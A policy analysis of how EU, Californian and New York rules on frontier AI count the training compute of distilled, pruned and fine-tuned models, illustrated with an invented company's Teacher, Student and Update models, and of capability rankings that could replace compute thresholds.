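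Publishing the synthetic data has a larger effect. If the company put Teacher's 2 trillion tokens on a public website, the compute used to generate them would no longer count, and Student's total would fall to 9 × 10^24. The compute for the discarded text probably wouldn't count either, because the Commission's rule on discards applies to models trained on data that is not public. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That reason makes sense for text that a developer happens to collect from the web, but much less sense for text that the developer generated and published itself.

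*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes exempting resources that a developer gets free from others. But it suggests that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before it began work on the model. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished component and then exclude it from the count.

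However, publishing would let rivals train their own students on Teacher's text. It would also help only until October, because Update's own training already comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company could also distill Teacher into a smaller model with 200 billion parameters and have that model write the 2 trillion tokens. Writing them would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing Student's total to 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The compute used to run Teacher for the middle model would be exempt because it would count as training a parent. Student might be somewhat worse because it learned from a weaker teacher, but the capacity gap means that it need not be.

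### Cases the annex leaves open

The Commission's rules are written for teachers that pass on their ability by writing text. The annex does not mention students that learn by matching the teacher's probabilities on existing text. If Teacher had read all 15 trillion of Student's training tokens to produce such probabilities, it would have used 2 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion = 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Student's total would be 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP if that compute counts and 9 × 10^24 if it doesn't, so whether it counts determines whether the EU presumes systemic risk.

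The compute used to run Teacher to produce probabilities probably counts toward the student's total. The general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the exemption for distillation covers only training the parent, not running it. It would also be odd to count the compute Teacher uses to generate a token but not the same compute when it scores one. A company could argue that probabilities are not synthetic data in the ordinary sense, and that the annex would have listed them if the Commission had wanted them included. On-policy distillation raises the same question, because the teacher only scores text that the student generates.

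Pruning brings two of the Commission's rules into conflict. A student pruned from a copy of Teacher starts from Teacher's weights, so the 3 × 10^26 FLOP spent on them counts under the rule on existing weights. But Teacher is also the student's parent in distillation, and the compute used to train a parent need not count. The first rule should prevail. The Commission applies the exemption "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which includes a model trained on its own earlier outputs. That model's own pre-training can hardly be excluded from its total, so the exemption must be limited to compute that enters the total only because of distillation.

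On that reading, the pruned student's total is more than 3 × 10^26, while the total for an equally capable student built from fresh weights is 1.3 × 10^25. The annex also does not provide for counting only the share of Teacher's training that matches the weights left after pruning.

It is also unclear how to count the compute when a company trains five students on the same synthetic text. Under a literal reading of the annex, all the compute used to generate the text counts toward each student's total, even though Teacher generated it only once.

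The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, whoever produced it, but a developer that buys text from a rival's service rarely knows how many parameters the rival's model has, which makes that compute hard to calculate. Casper and colleagues would let developers make reasonable estimates, for instance from the market price of compute, as long as they explain the estimates in an itemized report that an auditor can check.

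### California's "preceding foundation model"

Under the state laws, Student's status depends on whether Teacher's training compute counts. Student's own training used 9% of the 10^26-operation threshold. Adding the compute Teacher used to generate text, including text that was later discarded, still leaves the total below half the threshold. The state definitions do not mention synthetic data, but Student's status would be the same whether or not a court counted the compute used to generate it.

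In California the total must include the original training run, along with any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this total as cumulative. Update is a simple case because the company made it by fine-tuning Student. Its total therefore includes Student's and comes to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, before counting any of Teacher's compute. A pruned student is also fairly simple, since the developer makes it by altering a copy of Teacher, so its total includes Teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

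Student started from fresh weights, and for such a model the wording supports two readings.

On the narrow reading, Student is a new model with its own original training run. A developer applies a modification to something, and training Student did not change Teacher. The listed examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change existing weights, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like the items before it. New York's legislators also had separate wording for distilled models before they adopted California's, which suggests they didn't consider the general phrase an obvious substitute.

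The broad reading relies first on the word "preceding". A law meant to cover only further work on one model could have used simpler wording, as the June federal draft did by counting modifications that the developer applies "to such model". A preceding model implies a succeeding one, and Student succeeded Teacher in the product line and learned from it. The law's purpose also supports this reading. The California Department of Technology has to recommend updates so that the definition covers "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a student that scores just below the company's largest model can reasonably be counted as one of those.

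The narrow reading fits the statute's wording better, and the broad one has no obvious limit. Teacher generated 13% of Student's training text, and the statute gives no way to determine whether 13%, or even 1%, is enough to make Student a modification of Teacher. A developer needs to know this before training starts. But under the narrow reading, a company can keep its products below the Californian threshold just by starting each student from fresh weights.

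The FRONTIER Act would make the broad reading harder to defend. It replaces the June draft's "such model" with California's "preceding foundation model". However, it counts "substantial" modifications instead of material ones, and defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". Its examples are releasing a model's weights, adding a feature and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning. Training a student model is not one of these. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications.

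California may clarify its own wording sooner. The Department of Technology must report to the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how far in advance developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

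Compute does well on the first two considerations. Companies plan and pay for it before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but values it because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Casper and colleagues add that compute thresholds let regulators focus on the most advanced models and spare small developers.

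Distillation weakens both advantages. The company could calculate Student's own training compute in advance, but it could not know how much of Teacher's text it would discard, and that raised the total from 1.3 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25. Outsiders know even less. They may be able to estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips, but they cannot see what a model wrote inside the company or how much of it the company kept.

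Casper and colleagues argue that a student's total should include the compute used to train its teacher, because that training is integral to developing the student. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, from which V3 learned. They argue that if rules allow such omissions, companies will move as much of their work as possible into exempt activities. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, because cost and compute don't always rise together. Machine-written text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while text written by people is expensive and takes none. Passing either threshold would trigger the duties, whereas New York's original rule applied only to models that passed both the compute threshold and a $100 million cost floor.

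However, counting the teacher's compute in full would classify many weak students as frontier models along with the capable ones, and compute alone could not separate them. A 1-billion-parameter model for phones, trained on Teacher's text, would have a total of more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP and rank above every model that a rival had trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company made 20 such models, all 20 would count as frontier models.

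Other critics think training compute is becoming a less useful measure. Maldonado argues that the existing thresholds have no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used the 10^26-operation threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities, so two models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules.

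Thresholds for training compute also ignore the compute a model uses when it answers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. In a hypothetical example, enough extra compute at the time of use lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. Small students are well suited to this. Student uses a tenth as much compute per token as Teacher, so it can make ten attempts with the compute Teacher needs for one, which is useful wherever a program can check which attempt worked. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful first filter, as long as regulators do not rely on them alone.

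The number of models above the thresholds is growing. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (cited in Maldonado). The European threshold is ten times lower. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models looked set to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, Bertuzzi adds, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation.

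A higher threshold would shorten the list, but distilled models would be among the first to leave it. If the EU moved to 10^26, Student and Update would fall below the threshold, even with all of Teacher's discarded text counted in their totals. Only Teacher, which the company has never sold, would remain above it. The FRONTIER Act would tend to have the same effect, because the Commerce Department could only raise its threshold. The department would review the figure at least every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but those gains are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute.

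## Rules that follow a model's descent

A law can also cover a model because of what its developer made it from. Under such a law, the invented company would owe duties for Student because it came from Teacher, even if training Student took little compute. A model can descend from another by starting from its weights, as Update does from Student, or by training on its outputs, as Student does from Teacher. The EU's rules mainly cover descent through weights. New York's legislature passed a rule in 2025 that covered descent through outputs, then removed it nine months later.

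### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission defines "model" broadly because distillation and similar techniques blur the line between one model and the next. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data. Anything that the same provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later develops from that run is still the same model, whether the work happens before or after the model goes on sale.

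Update is therefore the same model as Student, provided the invented company makes it. The company need not write separate documentation for Update, but it must keep Student's documentation current. It must also assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions, which presumably include putting Update on sale. Compute also adds up over the model's lifecycle. If Student had stayed just under 10^25 FLOP in May, training Update would have taken the same model over the threshold, and the company would have had to notify the Commission then.

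The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed a stricter rule, under which a provider's changes to its own model would have produced a distinct model if they significantly changed its systemic risk. The Commission would have presumed such a change above roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold for systemic risk. Update used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company would have had to assess its risks separately. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, the Commission now applies a compute test only to other companies and never treats the original provider's later work as a new model.

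A provider's duties can also start later if its new model counts as the same model as an older one. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout each model's lifecycle. A provider that released a model in July 2025 and sells a further-trained version in 2026 can therefore use the later date. A third party that significantly changes an old model after 2 August 2025 probably cannot, since Clifford Chance (2025) reads the guidelines as applying the rules to it straight away.

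The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) alters what counts as a model. They mostly concern high-risk systems and AI-generated content.

### Two readings for Student

Student is harder to classify than Update because it learned from Teacher but also had its own pre-training run. The guidelines can be read as treating Student either as a separate model or as part of a single family model that began with Teacher's run.

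The separate-model reading relies on the definition of a large pre-training run. Student started from fresh weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which built its general capabilities. The April draft stated that another large run by the same company produces a distinct model. The final guidelines omit that sentence, but Clifford Chance still treats the large pre-training run as the central concept. The exemption for compute used to train a parent model also fits this reading. If a company's teacher and student were normally one model, the teacher's training would be part of that model's own training, and the exemption would rarely help.

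The family reading starts from the Commission's decision to define "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation blur the boundaries. The company could not have made Student as it did without Teacher, so in an ordinary sense Student's development was downstream of Teacher's pre-training run. The Commission may also have had a reason for dropping the draft's sentence about second runs. Its annex on compute allows for cases where parent and student are the same model, so the Commission did not assume that they are always different.

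The difference matters most for small students. Suppose the company also trains a 1-billion-parameter model for phones, from fresh weights and on the same 15 trillion tokens as Student. Its own training takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total is about 4.1 × 10^24 including the compute used to generate text with Teacher. That is below the threshold for systemic risk if the phone model counts separately, but if it counts as part of the family, it belongs to a model with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the company has to include it in its systemic risk assessment. The family reading requires less paperwork, however, because the company could cover all its variants with one notification and one set of documents.

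The separate-model reading is more convincing because it lets both passages in the guidelines apply. Developers often distill into a model after pre-training it, and the teacher is sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the same model, as with GLM-5. Teacher and student then share a pre-training run, so the broad definition counts them as one model, as it does with a pruned copy of the teacher. The definition need not treat a student that began with fresh weights as the same model as its teacher. The weakness of this reading is that the Commission gives no figure for how much data makes a run "large". A company could give a student a short run on fresh weights, mostly on its teacher's text, and argue for whichever status suited it.

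### When another company trains the model further

If a second company licenses Student's weights and makes Update, it is a downstream modifier, and the same-model rule does not apply to it. The European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

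The test is relative because training on the same amount of extra text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. Under a fixed threshold, a company could change a small model a great deal before reaching it. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the one-third threshold today and describes the test as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances.

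A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The table applies these rules to Update's 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Compute attributed to the original | One third | Does Update exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own training: 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
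| Plus Teacher's work writing text: 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus text the company discarded: 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher and Student as one family: 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | No |
| Unknown, original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Unknown, original does not have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |

Of the known totals, the annex uses cumulative compute for a model with systemic risk and, for any other general-purpose model, only the compute that directly updates its parameters.

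As a result, the second company's duties are heavier when it starts from a model that the EU considers less risky. If Teacher's text stayed private, Student's total is at least 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so Student is presumed to have systemic risk. The second company then falls short of a third and does not become a provider. If the first company published the text, Student's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for systemic risk. The second company then exceeds a third and becomes a provider. Its model also inherits the compute behind Student's weights, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would seem to owe the duties for systemic risk as well.

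The more compute the original provider used, the more a modifier can add without taking on duties. If the discarded text is counted, another company could add 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk. Under the family reading, it could add 10^26 FLOP. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still find a change below it significant, but a company planning a training run will probably rely on the one-third figure.

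The second company may not know which total is right. It can count Student's parameters from the weights, but it cannot tell how much text Teacher generated or how much of that text the first company discarded. Under either of the fixed figures it becomes a provider, though it would not if it knew that Student's true total was 1.3 × 10^25.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, since the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change.

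The one-third test applies to the model whose weights are modified, not to the teacher that supplied the training text. When DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's small Qwen models on text from R1, it modified the Qwen models, so R1's size would not affect the calculation. A company that trains a model from scratch on a rival's outputs has not modified the rival's model. It may be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. In that case, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

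Compute is also only a proxy for how much a model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. They suggest comparing how the original and the altered model behave, either by their profiles of abilities or by their answers to individual questions. Regulators could also predict the change from figures such as compute and data, which is faster and cheaper, but researchers would first have to test how well those figures predict real differences. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. A direct comparison would reveal Update's improvement in coding regardless of how anyone counted Student's compute.

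### Derivatives in California's vetoed bill

California's legislature tried to define derivatives in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos quote its definitions. The bill covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A separate category, "covered model derivative", included:

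- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes after training other than fine-tuning;
- a copy with fine-tuning below 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

All four kinds of derivative are copies. Student contains none of Teacher's weights, so it is hard to call it a copy of Teacher, although a pruned student might count as a modified copy. Pistillo and Villalobos think the language on other changes and on added software could have included distillation, but the word "copy" makes that doubtful. Update started from a copy of Student, but Student's own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so Student was not a covered model and Update is not a derivative of one.

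A May 2024 draft of the bill might have covered more models. It applied to models trained with enough compute to be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Distillation reduces the compute a developer needs to reach a given performance, so Student could have qualified even if it was not a copy of another model. The legislature replaced that wording before passing the bill.

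### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025, had two definitions of a frontier model. The first required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act's duties applied only to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, so a small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have had none.

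Student would probably have qualified. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26-operation training run at around $100 million, or $1 million for every 10^24 operations. At that rate, Student's own training cost $9 million, and the text from Teacher cost another $4 million. But computing gets cheaper, and at half the price, Student's own training would cost $4.5 million. The law would then cover Student only if the cost of Teacher's text also counted toward the $5 million threshold. Alston & Bird describes that threshold as the compute cost of the distillation, which could plausibly include running the teacher.

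The clause could also apply to successive generations of models. Once Student met the definition, it was itself a frontier model, so a model distilled from Student for more than $5 million would have been one too. Update is a less certain case because the company produced it by distillation followed by further training, and the definition did not mention further training.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 under an agreement with the legislature to amend it, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the amendment later that month. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports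 that the final definition of a frontier model leaves out distilled models. A distilled model now has to exceed the 10^26-operation threshold to count as a frontier model, like any other model. An article in the National Law Review, written before the amendment became law, incorrectly described the distillation clause as part of the amended act.

The amendment's stated aim was to bring New York's law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) traces the new categories of developer to California's law. Neither firm explains why the amendment dropped the distillation clause. There may have been no specific reason, since California's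 definition has no such clause and copying it would have removed New York's.

Illinois also uses California's definition of a frontier model, so none of the three state laws now mentions distillation in its definition. A distilled model's status under all three depends on the meaning of the disputed phrase "preceding foundation model".

### Two proposals for covering students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap. Under the first, an inheritance rule, the law would cover every student made from a teacher above the compute threshold, regardless of the student's own compute or whether the developer releases the teacher. The second is a lower threshold for students. They estimate that distillation and similar methods reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, so they would divide the threshold by ten, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

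The table applies both proposals to Student, Update and the phone model with 1 billion parameters, assuming that Update still counts as a student after further training.

| | Own training | With Teacher's text | Inheritance rule | US threshold of 10^25 | EU threshold of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Covered | Only if Teacher's text counts | Covered |
| Update | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
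| Phone model | 9 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^24 | Covered | Not covered | Only if Teacher's text counts |

The inheritance rule handles weak students poorly because it treats the phone model like Student, which is a hundred times larger. The lower threshold does better, at least in the United States, but its results depend on the factor of ten, which the evidence supports only loosely. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of two to five times for surpassing an earlier model in reinforcement learning, 10 to 15 times for matching it, and 50 times for MiniMA, a small model distilled from one of Meta's Llama models. Their comparison of training runs shows a saving of 2.5 times. Dividing by 2.5 instead of ten would give an American threshold of 4 × 10^25, which neither Student nor Update would reach.

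**Chains of several generations.** Suppose the company first distills Teacher into a model with 200 billion parameters, using 15 trillion tokens, and then uses that middle model to teach Student. The middle model's own training takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the American threshold, so Student inherits no status there, but it is above the EU threshold, so Student does inherit in the EU. Legislators could let students pass inherited status on to their own students, as New York's wording did. But then the chain has no natural end, and a weak model could be covered because of a teacher five generations back that nobody uses any more.

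If legislators set a lower threshold for distilled models, they would have to decide whether to divide the usual threshold by ten only once or again for each generation of distillation. Three divisions would bring the American threshold down to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU begins to call a model general-purpose. Dividing once is easier to defend. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher affects its student only through how well the teacher predicts text, so there is little reason to think that each generation cuts the compute needed by another factor of ten.

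**Mixed teachers.** Teacher wrote 13% of Student's training text. An inheritance rule without a minimum share would still apply if a covered teacher had written only 1% and uncovered models or people had written the rest. A minimum share is easy to state but measures influence poorly. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, a few thousand worked solutions greatly changed a small model's score on grade-school mathematics. Conversely, if a student has several specialized teachers, each just below the threshold, it may combine all their skills and inherit no duties. A lower threshold would still apply to that student, because it does not depend on the size of any one teacher.

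Text from AI models is all over the web, so a developer that trains on web pages is probably training on the outputs of covered models without knowing which ones. Read literally, the inheritance rule could cover almost every new language model. The lower threshold has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which models count as students. Exempting public text would solve this but would create the same loophole as the Commission's compute count, where a developer can publish its own teacher's text and then train on it. A better exemption would not apply to text that the developer itself had recently released, in line with what Casper and colleagues suggest for counting compute.

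### Keeping harmless derivatives out

The main objection to rules that follow descent is that they would cover too many models. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama. Most of these are small adaptations for particular uses, and many come from individuals or research groups. If they all inherited their parent's duties, regulators would receive tens of thousands of reports about models that add nothing to the parent's risks, and hobbyists would have to do compliance work that normally takes a dedicated staff.

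Pistillo and Villalobos raise this objection themselves against rules that count all fine-tuning. They would count fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this floor on published data on how models improve with scale, in which 14.4% more compute lowered a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they could reliably tell from noise. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so the floor would exclude nearly all the Llama derivatives. It would not exclude Update, whose extra training is 44% of Student's own compute, or 31% with Teacher's text included. Update exceeds the 15% floor under both counts, but meets the Commission's one-third test only under the first.

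New York's $5 million floor would have worked in a similar way for distilled models. At $1 million per 10^24 operations, the phone model costs about $4.1 million even with all of Teacher's text included, so it would fall below the floor, while Student, at $13 million, would not. The floor would therefore separate the two models that the inheritance rule treats alike. Legislators would have to adjust it as computing gets cheaper, or it would exempt larger students every year.

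But a floor based on cost or compute also misses important changes that require little of either. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which further training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model at some tasks. The floor can also miss capable small models. A model with 3 billion parameters would have to train on about 280 trillion tokens to cost $5 million, more than five times as many as Teacher was trained on. VibeThinker-3B, which came close to models hundreds of times its size in mathematics and coding, therefore almost certainly cost less than $5 million, unless its developer spent heavily on generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

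Legislators could use a capability floor instead, or as well. The law would presume that a student of a covered teacher is covered unless the developer showed with test results that it falls below the floor. The EU already has a similar procedure for models above its compute threshold, in which the provider bears the burden of proof. The phone model's developer could probably rebut the presumption easily. VibeThinker-3B would be a harder case, because it would meet the floor in mathematics but not in science.

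## Ranking models by capability

A capability floor for distilled models needs an agreed way to measure capability. The EU's AI Act already contains a loosely worded capability test, and several organizations publish rankings that a regulator could consult. The rankings differ in what they count as one model and when they add it, and these choices often determine where a small variant ranks.

### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

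The 10^25 presumption is a proxy for a model's capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this threshold to rise as models improve, so a model that would have qualified in 2025 may not qualify if a company first releases it in 2027.

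*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that some legal definitions set specific, measurable criteria for capability, while others use general terms and leave the details to later interpreters. The EU's test uses general terms. The Act calls for benchmarks and other technical tools but leaves the Commission to specify them in delegated acts, and the guidelines do not name any.

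A model belongs to the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. Under the guidelines, however, only compute triggers the duty to notify the Commission, through either the model's own total or a large enough modification of a model already in the class. A company with a very strong student model below 10^25 FLOP could therefore owe the systemic-risk duties without having to notify the Commission, and it would have no official test for whether those duties apply.

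A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to rebut the resulting presumption by arguing in its notification that the model is an exception, usually because it does not match the most advanced models. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, if training is still under way, with forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, training data and training techniques, and it considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides and, if it agrees, end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

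A provider cannot exempt a model from the class by citing existing or planned safeguards. The Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing risks that the model still poses. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, also covered dangerous models even if users received them with technical safeguards. If safeguards exempted a model, a company could avoid the obligations by adding filters, even though a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them.

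The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as part of the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A student model trained with little compute could therefore qualify partly because millions of people use it. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. The guidelines describe no similar review for models that entered the class through the compute presumption.

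### Student, Update and the comparison with Teacher

If Teacher's text stayed private, Student's total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the EU presumes that it has systemic risk. The invented company could try to rebut this. It helps that Student is only 30% over the threshold. Student's scores are also slightly below Teacher's, but this is weak evidence because the definition refers to the most advanced models in the plural, and Student could trail Teacher while matching another leading company's best model.

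It is harder to argue that Update falls outside the class, because it beats Teacher at coding. It still trails in biology, and the guidelines do not specify whether a model must match the leaders in every subject or just one. Matching them in one should be enough when that subject is dangerous, since the Act defines systemic risk by effects on matters such as public health and security. If the Commission had accepted the company's arguments about Student in May, the company would probably have to notify again in October, because Update is legally the same model as Student and a large gain in coding changes the facts behind the decision.

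The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the top score rises by about six points between May and October, so Student would have to improve by the same amount to avoid falling further behind. A provider hoping to rebut the presumption therefore benefits from notifying late, ideally just after a rival releases a better model, but the two-week deadline limits how long it can wait.

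It is unclear whether an unreleased model like Teacher belongs among "the most advanced models". The phrase includes no requirement that a model be on sale. But "recorded" suggests results that someone outside the company can look up. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and writing training text for Student looks like development.

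Leaving Teacher out of the ranking is the stricter choice for Student. If Teacher were included, Student would have to be more capable to count as a frontier model, and the company could use its own secret model to argue that the product it sells is not very advanced. Only the company could produce the test results for that argument. The better reading therefore compares Student with models on the market, whatever duties may apply to Teacher.

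Counting unreleased models can change which model ranks first. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported scores on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scored 179.4, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3, about seven points above Fable 5.2.

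### How evaluators define the frontier

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark is only informative for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, dealt with this by giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finding the values that best fit the known results. In its logistic form, the relationship is:

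> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. Models four and five units above the difficulty score 98.2% and 99.3%, which are too close to tell the models apart reliably, but a harder benchmark would separate them. The method links about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, including models with no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that estimates vary with the testing setup.

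Even with one score per model, identifying the frontier models requires a rule, and Epoch AI has used several. Its default, which the evaluation organization METR has also used, counts every model that scored strictly higher than all earlier releases. Another counts only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, leaving out minor variants.

The two rules treat small models differently. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o1, appears in Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models with a score of 136.6 in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December with 142.7. The rule that excludes minor variants would presumably drop o1-mini, even though it was among the best reasoning models available for three months. Student or Update could join the frontier under the record-setting rule by beating every earlier release, but under the rule that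 excludes minor variants, their inclusion would depend on whether the company sold them as main releases.

A model can also set a record by only a small margin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025 (90% confidence interval 142.6 to 147.3) and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April (145.3 to 148.5), but the intervals overlap. These scores are precise enough for plotting a trend, but a company that had to spend millions of dollars on compliance because of such a gap would have grounds to object.

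Epoch AI's work on compute trends has used a third definition, which counts a model as frontier if it is among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Student and some of the best models on sale would have little chance of making that list. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning. A ranking by compute could therefore put a record-setting Claude model below the older Grok 3, which passed 10^26 FLOP.

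As 机器之心 reported, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan says developers still need a lot of compute for experiments and for generating training data, as the invented company did with Teacher. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers.

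Artificial Analysis ranks a model at a particular effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Its entry "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)" describes the model at its highest setting. The index can include a model before its public release. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a new version of the index while the public still could not use it, which Mowshowitz (2026) complained about in *AI #192*. Teacher could have topped such an index in the same way if the company had wanted the publicity.

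METR estimates an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. Task length means how long the task takes human professionals, so an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours has a two-hour horizon. METR tests a working agent, so the software around the model affects the result as well as the weights. Because the tasks are mostly in software, Update might rank above Teacher.

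| Ranking | What it ranks | When a model joins | Small or distilled versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, record-setters | A model's combined benchmark results | When it beats every earlier release | Included if they set a record |
| Epoch AI's index, named releases | The same | When one of three companies releases a main numbered version | Minor variants excluded |
| Epoch AI's compute ranking | Training compute | At release, if among the ten largest | Rarely large enough |
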